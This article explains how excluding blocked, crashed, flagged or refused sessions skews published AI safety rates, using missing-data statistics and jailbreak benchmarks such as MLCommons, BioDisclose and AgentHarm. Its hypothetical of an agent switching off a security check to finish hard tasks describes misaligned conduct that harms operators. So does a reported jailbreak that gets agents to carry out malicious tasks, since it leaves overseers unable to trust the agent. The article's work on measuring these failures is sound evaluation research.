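# How excluding flagged or anomalous sessions biases reported AI safety rates

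## What a safety rate counts and where sessions drop out

A safety rate is the share of sessions in which an AI system did something unsafe, so a lower rate is better. A session is a single use or test that could have ended in a failure: a conversation, a test prompt with its response, or an AI agent's run through a task with tools. A failure is any unsafe outcome the evaluation counts, such as giving usable instructions for a crime. Developers publish these rates with new models, researchers use them to compare defences, and operators compute them from logs of real use. When every session is an attempt to make the system misbehave, the rate is usually called the attack success rate.

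The arithmetic is one division. Nearly all the judgment lies in deciding what to divide by what.

Suppose a team sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests (the numbers are invented). A filter in front of the model stops 150 of them, 10 end in a crash, and 840 get a response. A grader, the person, program or language model that decides whether a session was a failure, gives a usable verdict on 800 of the responses and marks 80 as failures. A colleague then reads the 800 graded requests and finds that 50 were not harmful. The chatbot had helpfully answered 20 of those, and the grader had marked all 20 as failures. The team drops the 50 and publishes 60 failures in 750 sessions, or 8.0 percent.

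Each step is defensible, but the same results could also be reported as 10.0 percent (80 of 800, before the clean-up) or 6.7 percent (60 of 900, if the 150 blocked requests count as safe because no user received anything harmful). The 8.0 percent is an answered-only rate, which covers only requests that produced an answer. The 6.7 percent is close to a system-level rate, which describes the whole product, including filters, over all requests sent. It falls short of one because it omits the 50 sessions that crashed or got no verdict. A developer who wants to run the model without the filter can use neither figure, because the 150 blocked requests would reach the model and nobody knows how it would have answered them.

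An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and statisticians state it before choosing a method. In *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*, Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues use the word for a precise definition of the treatment effect.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to attack success rates. Their main example is a pair of rates that measure different things. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for an older one. They judged a single response per request for the older attack, but for their own they generated 392 responses per request and judged the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. If a request draws an unsafe answer one time in a hundred, the probability of at least one unsafe answer in 392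 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The choice of grader can change a rate even more, without anyone deleting a session. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. A keyword check that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 in 150 cases, or 96.0 percent. A language model that graded the answers for useful harmful content found 4, or 2.7 percent. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Technical set-up can also change the rate without any deletions. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues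 (2025) ran one attack on one model under several reasonable configurations and got rates from 71 to 85 percent.

### From request to percentage

Selection starts before the first request goes out. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests how well models withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe cutting about 12,000 practice prompts to 264. They tried the prompts on twelve systems, kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely, and ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 per category of harm, preferring short and direct prompts. This selection process is unusually well documented. Beyer and colleagues found that other evaluations used subsets of 40, 50 or 100 prompts, often with little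 or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them.

Next, a provider's filter may block the request or the response, so that no answer comes back. This is different from the model itself declining in words. Evaluators may leave blocked sessions out because there is nothing to grade. Vendors report these blocks differently. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a block as a normal response carrying a refusal marker, while Microsoft says an unsafe prompt on Azure OpenAI produces a "400 Bad Request" error. A cleaning rule that drops errors would therefore delete blocked requests for Azure OpenAI but keep them for Anthropic.

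Settings in the testing software also affect what happens to a blocked request. In Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the request normally goes on to scoring and typically gets a zero, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The evaluator can instead turn it into an error or have a different Claude model answer it. The last option keeps the session, but the response no longer comes from the model under test.

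Sessions also drop out when they crash. A server failure isn't evidence about the model's behavior, so evaluators usually want to exclude those sessions. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* shows how to tolerate a set share of errors, such as 10 percent, and leave the failed sessions unscored. Another evaluation library, MASEval, counts errors that the agent caused and by default excludes database failures, faults in the simulated user, and timeouts. Excluding timeouts is questionable, since an agent may run out of time because the network stalled or because it was forty steps into a task it should have refused. Retrying crashed sessions avoids the missing scores, but UK AISI warns that it gives extra attempts to any inputs that trigger crashes.

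Finished sessions can also go missing if the evaluation process dies before they are written to the log file, though Inspect keeps a recovery copy for three days. Agent runs sometimes hang, get killed, and hang again on every retry. An operator can break the loop by recording the hung runs as errors, and the log may then show the status "success". This is a sensible way to end a stuck job, but the rate then excludes exactly the runs that behaved strangely.

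At the grading stage, UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a model response in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator, but a grader's verdict in the wrong format leaves the session ungraded and removes it from the denominator. In the page's example of four sessions, one is correct, one is incorrect, one is lost to a scoring error and one has an unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 1/2 because only the first two count. If the third session had instead crashed during the task, and the evaluator had chosen to score its unfinished state as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3. Inspect reports how many sessions went unscored, but only after averaging repeated runs of the same prompt. If one of two runs is correct and the other is ungraded, the default average is a perfect score and the unscored count is zero.

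Even when the grader returns a verdict, it can be wrong, and the error rate depends on the responses being graded. When checked against human labels, the MLCommons grader passed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates cannot have held across the benchmark itself, because a grader that wrongly flags 37.9 percent of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 percent, even for a perfectly safe system. The published unsafe rates are 11.08 percent without jailbreaks and 18.65 percent with them.

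Data cleaning comes next, and it removes sessions mostly on the basis of flags. A flag is a mark that a filter, a monitor or a person puts on a session and that may lead to its removal. An operator who wants to know how often ordinary customers meet harmful content has good reason to set aside sessions flagged as adversarial, from professional testers or people trying jailbreaks for fun. Removing sessions flagged as out of scope can be just as reasonable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for one of the ten prompts in the political category. They considered seven others borderline and two harmless.

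Whole blocks of sessions can be left out at publication. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but report on eleven, because the grader could not properly handle the twelfth. They selected ten systems but report on eight, because the hosting company changed its catalogue before the other two had finished. They disclose both omissions. Their published rates divide unsafe responses by responses evaluated, so responses that were never evaluated are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

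### Restricting, excluding and recoding

Evaluators tend to say "we filtered the data" for three acts with quite different consequences.

Restricting means narrowing the population that the rate describes in advance. MLCommons left out specialised advice (legal, medical, financial and electoral) because its safety standard requires only a disclaimer on such answers, and anyone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. The resulting rate covers eleven categories of harm instead of twelve, but the omission doesn't make it wrong. Replacing a garbled attack prompt before any tested system has seen it is also a restriction, although MLCommons took the replacements from a different attack of the same general type.

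Excluding a session means removing it from both the numerator and the denominator after the system has acted. The rate is still supposed to describe the same population, but it is calculated from a different set of sessions. Clinical trials face this problem when patients abandon a treatment, and the standard defence is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to. After testing, the MLCommons team found that one of the tested models had also helped to write one of the attacks. They kept the affected sessions and calculated that dropping them could have lowered that model's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of the model's share of safe responses, which was too little to change its grade.

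Recoding keeps the session in the denominator and assigns its verdict by rule. Counting every blocked request as safe is recoding, and so is marking a malformed answer incorrect, as Inspect does. Evaluators can often choose between recoding and excluding. Huang and colleagues noticed that their grader was marking responses as successful attacks when they contained only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown word, so they filtered those responses out. They had hundreds of responses per request, so each request probably stayed in the count. In a test with one response per request, the same filter would delete the session. The failure rate among the remaining sessions would then be higher than if the empty response had been recoded as safe, which is the more natural reading.

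One way to tell a restriction from an exclusion is to check whether someone could apply the rule by reading only the request. Removing the 50 harmless requests in the invented example looks like a restriction, and it would have been one if the team had screened all 1,000 requests before sending them. But the colleague read only the 800 graded ones, so harmless requests among the 150 blocked stayed in and still count as safe sessions in the 6.7 percent. If the colleague had checked only the sessions marked as failures, as people tend to do, removing harmless requests could only have lowered the rate.

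### Why a session is missing

The bias from excluding sessions depends on the share removed and on how much their failure rate differs from that of the sessions kept. Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing.

Data are missing completely at random when every session has the same chance of being lost, whatever it contained. For example, a disk fault might wipe a random tenth of the logs. The safety rate is then less precise because it is based on fewer sessions, but the loss doesn't bias it.

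Data are missing at random when the chance of losing a session depends on something in the log but, among sessions with the same logged value, is unrelated to whether the session was a failure. Suppose the grader times out more often on Zulu responses than on English ones, but within each language the timed-out responses are unsafe as often as the others. The raw rate then gives Zulu too little weight. Because the log records the language, an analyst can correct this by computing a rate for each language and weighting it by that language's share of the original sessions.

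Data are missing not at random when an outcome's chance of being missing depends on the outcome itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. A clear example is a language-model grader that refuses to grade the most dangerous responses. The worst failures never receive a verdict, and reweighting the milder ones cannot correct for their absence.

An evaluator cannot tell from the log alone which of the last two situations applies, because that would require the missing verdicts. But the evaluator usually knows what purpose, if any, the removal mechanism served. A disk fault has none, whereas engineers build a safety filter to catch the requests most likely to end in harm. The better the filter works, the less the blocked requests resemble the ones that got through.

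## How removing sessions changes the rate

Suppose someone knows the outcome of every session, including the ones a team later deletes. Let e be the share of sessions deleted, r_kept the failure rate among the sessions that remain, and r_excluded the failure rate among the deleted ones. The true rate over all sessions is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

true rate = (1 − e) × r_kept + e × r_excluded

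The team publishes r_kept. Subtracting the true rate from it leaves the error:

error = e × (r_kept − r_excluded)

Removing sessions that failed more often than the kept ones lowers the reported failure rate, so the system looks safer than it is. If the removed sessions failed less often, the rate rises and the system looks more dangerous than it is.

Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper apply it to a survey of clothing expenses in which the people who answer report $201 on average. If 5 percent don't answer and would have reported $228 on average, the survey's estimate is $1.35 too low. If they would have reported $501, it is $15 too low. When 40 percent don't answer, the two errors are $10.80 and $120. So losing 5 percent of the sample causes a larger error when those people are very different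 from the rest ($15) than losing 40 percent who are nearly the same ($10.80).

The share of sessions removed is a poor guide to the error in the reported rate. A 2008 compilation of 59 studies, cited by the National Academies, found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. An evaluator who writes "we excluded only 2 percent of sessions" hasn't disclosed how much the rate in the excluded sessions differs from the rate in the rest, which usually matters more than the share removed.

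### The same error in odds

The trouble with the first formula is that r_excluded is usually unknown. A second version starts from the removal mechanism, which engineers may know more about. It uses odds, meaning failures divided by safe sessions, so a 1 percent failure rate is odds of 1 to 99. Removal leaves some fraction of the failures and some fraction of the safe sessions. Dividing what is left of one by what is left of the other gives

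reported odds = true odds × P(kept | failure) / P(kept | safe)

where P(kept | failure) is the probability that a failed session stays in the data.

Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, derive this relation from Bayes' rule for COVID-19 tests, which in early 2020 went mostly to people who were likely to be ill. In New York, 42.5 percent of tests were positive on April 7, and they estimate that about 7.5 percent of the population was infected (95 percent interval, 3.3 to 17.1 percent). Under the odds formula, these figures imply that an infected person was about nine times as likely to be tested as an uninfected one, with a range of about 4 to 22 times.

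Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sessions in a log failed, so the true failure rate is 1 percent. Before computing the rate, the operator runs a cleaning filter that removes 50 percent of the failures (50 sessions) and 2 percent of the safe sessions (198 sessions). The log now has 50 failures in 9,752 sessions, and the operator publishes a rate of 0.51 percent.

The filter removed only 2.5 percent of the log and the rate fell by almost half. Both formulas agree on this:

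- The 248 deleted sessions had a failure rate of 20.2 percent, so the error is 0.0248 × (0.51 − 20.16), or −0.49 percentage points.
- The true odds are 100 to 9,900. Multiplying them by 0.50/0.98 gives 50 to 9,702, which is again 0.51 percent.

Even a good filter can distort the published rate. A filter that flags half the failures and 2 percent of the safe sessions might be quite useful for finding incidents. One that flagged 90 percent of the failures would be more useful still, but excluding the flagged sessions would lower the published rate to 0.10 percent, even though the same 100 failures had happened.

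If k is the ratio of the two probabilities and r is the true rate, the reported rate is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). *Using excess deaths and testing statistics to determine COVID-19 mortalities* uses the same expression for both under-testing and over-testing of infected people. When failures are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the reported rate is roughly k times the true rate. In the example, k is 0.51.

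When sessions are removed in successive steps, the k values multiply. Suppose the operator next deletes very short sessions, removing 40 percent of the remaining safe sessions but only 10 percent of the remaining failures. This second step has a k of 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and the two steps together have a k of about 0.77. The published rate rises to 0.77 percent, which is closer to the true rate than before, but only because two unrelated errors happened to partly offset each other.

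### Rare failures

Removing 1 percent of sessions can remove every failure if 1 percent of sessions fail, but it barely changes the failure rate if half of them fail. The table shows how much the rate can change when 100 of 10,000 sessions are removed, first if as many of them as possible were failures and then if all were safe.

| True failure rate | Rate if the 100 lost sessions were failures | Rate if they were safe |
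|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

Removing a small share of responses can hide a smaller proportion of the failures in benchmarks built from attacks than in ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer. At the 11 percent unsafe rate that MLCommons published for prompts without jailbreaks, removing 1 percent of the responses could hide at most about 9 percent of the failures.

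The table also shows that a small exclusion can make a rare failure look much rarer, but not much more common. With a true rate of 1 percent in 10,000 sessions, deleting about 50 failures halves the rate, while doubling it would require deleting 5,000 safe sessions.

Large exclusions can change the failure rate noticeably, and they aren't unusual in logs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions failed, and 4,000 of the sessions that didn't fail contain only a greeting. Deleting those 4,000 raises the rate from 1 percent to 1.67 percent. An operator might have a good reason to delete them if the rate is meant to describe substantive conversations, but then the two rates describe different things and aren't comparable.

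Human review can raise the reported rate further, because reviewers often see only a selected part of the traffic. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach a grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. If failed sessions are ten times as likely as safe ones to reach the grader, k is 10 and a true rate of 1 percent appears as 9.2 percent.

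Deleting sessions can raise or lower a failure rate, but it can only lower a count of failures or leave it unchanged. Similarly, Groves and Couper note that a survey total based only on respondents is always too low when the quantity cannot be negative.

### When removal does no harm

The error is zero when the deleted and kept sessions failed at the same rate (k = 1). The random disk fault mentioned earlier comes close to this case.

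Reweighting can correct the rate in some of the other cases, such as the grader that times out more often on Zulu. Suppose 8,000 English sessions contain 40 failures and 2,000 Zulu sessions contain 60, so the true rate is 1 percent. If the grader times out on half of the Zulu sessions, safe and unsafe alike, 70 failures remain in 9,000 sessions, a rate of 0.78 percent. Weighting each language's failure rate by its original share of sessions recovers the 1 percent (0.8 × 0.5 percent + 0.2 × 3 percent). Groves and Couper describe the same correction for surveys in which employment differs by education and race, but respondents and nonrespondents within each group have the same employment rate.

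*Big data, big problems* (2021) derives the error algebraically for two groups that answer a survey at different rates. The error is zero if the groups have the same outcome rate, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the underlying rate. In the language example, the error is −0.22 percentage points. If the failure rate doubles in both languages, the error doubles to −0.44 points, even though the grader times out exactly as before. An analyst therefore can't assume that the error from a constant exclusion rule cancels out when comparing safety rates over time.

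Removing sessions can also bias comparisons between groups. Groves and Couper show that the errors cancel when both groups lose the same share of cases and the gap between kept and lost cases is the same in both. If the gap is 30 points in both groups, but one group loses 5 percent of its cases and the other loses 50 percent, the errors are 1.5 and 15 points, so the comparison is off by 13.5 points.

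A sensible first step is to compare the share of sessions removed from each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which studies how the name on a résumé affects the way language models summarise it, discarded summaries that broke the required format or leaked the name. It discarded between 4.03 and 4.10 percent of summaries in each of eight groups of names defined by race and gender. This is good evidence that the filter did not target one group, but it doesn't show whether the discarded summaries were worse for some names than for others. Any effect would probably be small, because if the gap between two groups were 10 points larger among the discarded summaries than among the kept ones, including them would change the measured gap by only about 0.4 points.

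Deleting data for a good reason can still bias the result. For example, benchmark designers may want to discard questions that a model saw in training, since its score on them is inflated. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) finds that a detector misses some of these questions, so some of the inflation remains. The detector also flags some clean questions by mistake, and the remaining set may no longer represent the original benchmark.

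### Why more sessions do not help

Neither formula contains the number of sessions. With a hundred times as much traffic, the example filter deletes a hundred times as many failures and the reported rate is still 0.51 percent. But the confidence interval, the range usually given with a rate to show its uncertainty, gets narrower. The intervals below use a standard method (Wilson's), and the true rate is 1 percent in every case.

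| Sessions before filtering | Failures among sessions kept | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 of 975 | 0.51% | 0.22% to 1.19% |
| 10,000 | 50 of 9,752 | 0.51% | 0.39% to 0.68% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 of 975,200 | 0.51% | 0.50% to 0.53% |

Only the smallest study has an interval that contains the true rate. The calculation uses the number of kept sessions and the failures among them, and treats the kept sessions as a random sample. It measures how much the published rate would vary if the operator collected new traffic and filtered it in the same way. The filter's effect is the same each time, so the interval doesn't account for it.

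In early 2021, a survey run through Facebook asked about 250,000 Americans a week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared its results with official vaccination counts. By May, the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on their chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, stayed close to the official figures. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Facebook survey's April estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

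Their calculation rests on an identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of sessions kept, ρ is the correlation between being kept and having failed, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the true rate. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any removal rule. It is equivalent to the first formula in this section, but this form can be used to find how large a random sample would have been just as accurate.

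In the filter example, ρ is about −0.31. A random sample of 400 of the 10,000 sessions would typically have been off by the same half a percentage point. With a million sessions and the same filter, the equivalent random sample is still only a little over 400. An operator who can properly grade 1,000 randomly chosen sessions is better off publishing a rate from those than from the 975,200 sessions left after filtering.

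Much weaker correlations can greatly reduce the accuracy of a very large sample. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. With that correlation, a survey of 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The kept data alone are not enough to estimate ρ, because every session in them has the same value for "kept", which leaves no variation to correlate with failure. Estimating ρ requires outside information, such as the official vaccination counts, or a second look at the deleted sessions. Worst-case bounds and tipping points, covered later, are ways to reason about the error without that information.

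Kawano and colleagues tested the effect on PRISM, a complete dataset of conversations in which people rated every response from a language model. They made responses the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as other responses, then analysed each sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not remove the error, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true average far less than 95 percent of the time. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method for supplementing a small set of human grades, adds a model's predictions for all the ungraded sessions and uses the graded sessions to correct those predictions. Kawano and colleagues explain that it does not solve this problem either, because the correction comes from the same unrepresentative sample.

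### Selecting on what the system did

Besides biasing a single rate, removing sessions can create a relationship between two unrelated variables in the sessions that remain. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Someone who hears the bell and sees one coin showing tails knows that the other must be heads, so the coins are related among the tosses that rang the bell.

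Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut, such as switching off a security check. She runs 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, but keeps only the runs in which the agent finished because she expects to learn little from unfinished runs. The agent takes the shortcut in 10 percent of runs on both easy and hard tasks. It always finishes easy tasks, but it finishes hard ones 80 percent of the time with the shortcut and 20 percent without it.

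| | Shortcuts in all runs | Shortcuts in finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Hard tasks | 50 of 500 (10%) | 40 of 130 (31%) |
| Total | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 630 (14%) |

The evaluator discarded unfinished runs, which included most of the agent's honest attempts at hard tasks. As a result, the remaining runs falsely suggest that difficult work makes the agent break rules three times as often.

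Reweighting by difficulty makes the error worse. Hard tasks were half of the original runs but are only a fifth of the finished ones. An analyst who restored their original weight, as in the language example, would get 20 percent, twice the true rate. Adjusting for recorded difficulty doesn't remove the bias because, within the hard tasks, a run's chance of being kept still depends on whether it took the shortcut.

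The false relationship appears because the shortcut helps runs finish on hard tasks and makes no difference on easy ones. If it had raised the chance of finishing from 20 to 80 percent on both, the shortcut rate among finished runs would have been 31 percent on both. Difficulty would correctly have looked irrelevant, but the rate would have been too high on both. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* studies how this bias depends on the way two causes combine to affect selection.

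Munafò and colleagues found what looks like a real case in a long-running British study of parents and children. Among about 7,000 mothers, a genetic score for smoking had no detectable relation to whether they held a degree. Among the roughly 800 with data in a sub-study that required DNA samples from several points in time, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 20 percent higher odds of holding a degree. The sub-study was less likely to include smokers and more likely to include mothers with degrees.

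In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how language models' scores change when evaluators keep only the problems a model originally answered correctly. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the right new value, so a higher score is better. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7 percent of all 1,000 problems but on 58.1 percent of the 515 it had originally answered correctly. By the first formula, its score on the other 485 must have been about 43 percent.

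All four models that made mistakes scored higher after the filter, by 1.6 to 7.4 points, although two of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. For two models that got everything right in short control runs, the filter removed nothing and the score stayed the same.

Most of the gap remains unexplained. Pan and Pan tested whether it arises because keeping correct answers keeps easier problems, but reweighting GLM-5.3's correct answers by the number of operations in each problem removed only 23 to 34 percent of it. They had also suspected that some models reach the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses their written reasoning, but their detector found no shortcuts in the main runs. They could measure the gap only because they had scored the problems that the filter would have removed.

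## Requests that were blocked or refused

Pan and Pan could go back and score the problems their filter would have removed, but an evaluator cannot do this when a provider blocks her request, because there is no response to score. She needs a rule for how to count the blocked session, and the right rule depends on what she wants to know.

Counting a blocked request as safe gives the safety rate for the whole system, while excluding it gives the rate for answered requests only. Evaluators who are testing ability instead of safety often count a blocked request as a wrong answer. The score then measures how much work a customer can get out of the product, and it may badly understate what the model can do.

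A refusal written by the model raises the same choice, although it leaves text to grade. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public safety benchmarks to six models. Jordan logged provider blocks separately from refusals because a user's next message may get past a refusal but not a block.

### One system, two disclosure rates

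In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) measured how often AI systems reveal dangerous biomedical detail. Experts wrote 24 scenarios in six areas, such as pathogen biology and human gene editing. The team put each scenario into four framings (role-play, an academic document, a historical reconstruction and a step-by-step breakdown), worded each framing five ways, and sent each of the resulting 480 prompts to five systems.

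A rule-based program graded each response on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 is a refusal or safe redirection, level 1 covers general concepts, level 2 covers relevant parameters, materials or some of the steps, and level 3 is a complete workflow. The main rate counts every response at level 2 or above. If a response opened with a refusal but then gave the details, the program graded the details. The team did not rely on a language model as the grader because it might refuse to assess such material.

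| System | Detailed disclosures in 480 prompts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 9.2% | 3.1% to 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 103 | 21.5% | 13.8% to 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 176 | 36.7% | 24.8% to 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 236 | 49.2% | 43.3% to 54.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 307 | 64.0% | 54.6% to 73.1% |

The intervals are wide because the 20 versions of each scenario are closely related, so the test has 24 independent scenarios, not 480. Complete workflows were much rarer, ranging from 1 response for Claude Sonnet 5 to 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a check against 250 responses labelled by people, the grader found 91 percent of the detailed disclosures, and it was right about 85 percent of the responses it marked as detailed.

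Only GPT-5.6-Sol had requests blocked by its provider, 93 out of 480. Zhu and colleagues count these as level 0 in the main rate because the user received nothing, which gives 103 disclosures in 480 requests, or 21.5 percent. They also report the rate without the blocked requests, which is 103 in 387, or 26.6 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol ranks second either way.

The gap of about 5 points follows from the first formula in the previous section. The excluded sessions have a failure rate of zero by rule, so the gap equals the share excluded times the failure rate among the rest (0.194 × 26.6), and it widens as a filter blocks more.

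Neither rate shows how often GPT-5.6-Sol would disclose details without its filter. The 21.5 percent figure would do so only if the model would have given no detailed answer to any of the 93 blocked requests. The 26.6 percent figure would do so only if the model would have disclosed details as often on those requests as on the ones that got through, although the filter presumably blocked them because they looked dangerous. The model might have refused nearly all of them itself, since the most blatant requests are often the easiest to recognise, or it might have answered most of them. If it had disclosed details in all 93, its rate would have been 40.8 percent, higher than Gemini's 36.7 percent.

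Zhu and colleagues do not try to guess. They aimed to test deployed systems, and the 21.5 percent figure is right for that purpose.

The results for single topics are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol gave no detailed disclosure on any of the 80 pathogen prompts, but the result would have been the same whether the filter had stopped every request or the model had refused every one. The difference matters much more to a company that plans to run the model behind a different filter than to a customer using the product.

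The other four systems may have filters too. If a filter replaces a harmful response with a polite refusal, an outside evaluator sees no block and would record the refusal as the model's own.

### When a block counts as a wrong answer

In a capability test, a block has the opposite effect on how good the system looks. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models a set of invented documents, such as letters, receipts and logbook notes, with a logic puzzle hidden inside. In most versions the content is harmless. Models get an F1 score from 0 to 1 for recovering the hidden facts, and they lose marks for both missing and wrong facts.

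Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.023 over the 600 puzzles, the lowest of the 25 scores. Its provider's filter blocked 585 attempts and one more failed in transmission, so the highest score it could have received was 0.023. On the 14 puzzles that got through, some of them among the hardest in the set, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

Eisner treats the unanswered puzzles as "missing mass", a part of the test that produced no evidence about the model. The number answered appears beside each score, and a separate table divides the problems into filter blocks, transmission failures and invalid answers. Eisner flags scores with a lot of missing mass as lower bounds. For Claude Fable 5.1 that bound is nearly useless, because the score without blocks could have been anything from 0.023 to almost 1. The 14 answers suggest it would have been high, but the filter determined which 14 puzzles were answered.

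The way blocked puzzles are counted also changes the rankings. Claude Fable 5 answered 393 puzzles and scored 0.625 over all 600, which ranks it 23rd of 25. Dividing its score by the share of puzzles it answered gives about 0.95, and adjusting every model's score this way moves it up to fourth. The adjusted score is too high if the blocked puzzles were harder for it than the others. The blocks weren't random, since the filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles in formal notation, but the model answered most of those written in prose. A benchmark that scores blocks as failures therefore partly measures which inputs get past a filter.

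A good argument for keeping refusals in the denominator is that a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining the hard questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and server errors as wrong. This makes sense for an exam, where a blank answer gets no marks.

Counting refusals as failures is riskier in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of hacking tasks and solves the rest. Its score of 50 percent might suggest that it can't solve the tasks it refused, but it may only be unwilling, and a jailbreak could change that. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts refused runs as failures on the Cybench hacking tasks but reports the refusal rate separately, so readers can see how much of a low score could be due to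 refusals.

### Scores on the answered tasks only

Suppose a cautious system and an open one receive the same 100 harmful requests, 60 blatant and 40 subtle. The cautious system refuses all the blatant requests and answers the subtle ones. The open system answers all 100, though many of its answers are harmless.

| | Cautious system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to blatant requests | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
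| Harmful answers to subtle requests | 20 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Rate over all requests | 20% | 36% |
| Rate over answered requests | 50% | 36% |

The cautious system does better on both types of request, but its answered-only rate is worse because refusing the blatant requests removes the easy cases from that rate. The open system's rate includes the 60 blatant requests, on which it mostly behaved well, while the cautious system's rate covers only the 40 that are hard to recognise. On the 40 requests that both answered, the comparison is 50 percent against 60 percent. This ranks the systems correctly but leaves out the blatant requests, where they differ most.

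Something similar happened in Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*. They gave AI agents explicitly malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, with simulated tools to carry them out. The harm score is the average share of the grading criteria that an agent met, and a second score covers only the tasks that the agent did not refuse. These are the results for three models of that time, without a jailbreak:

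| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score, all tasks | Harm score, non-refused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% |

The order of the three models reverses completely when only accepted tasks are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the least harm overall but was the most effective on the roughly 39 of 264 tasks it accepted.

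Andriushchenko and colleagues sensibly used the second score to test whether a jailbroken agent is still competent. They compared its score on malicious tasks it did not refuse with its score on harmless versions of the tasks. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 percent on the non-refused malicious tasks and 82.0 percent on the harmless versions, so the attack apparently had not reduced its competence.

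The harm score on non-refused tasks would be a badly misleading measure of safety, because by that measure the same jailbreak made Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly safer. The jailbreak cut the model's refusals from 85.2 to 16.7 percent and raised its overall harm score from 13.5 to 68.7 percent, but its score on non-refused tasks fell from 91.0 to 81.9 percent. Those last two figures are averages over different sets of tasks, about 39 before the attack and 220 after it.

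An average over a few accepted tasks can also be unstable. On a private set of 132 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall harm score was 12.0 percent, close to its 13.5 percent on the public set. But its score on the about 35 private tasks it did not refuse was 37.4 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for non-refused tasks on the public set.

The team skipped about 16 percent of the behaviors for the Gemini models because of an API error with tools that take no arguments, so these models faced a different set of tasks. This probably biased the results less than selection by refusal, since the error depended on the tools and not on whether the model was willing to help.

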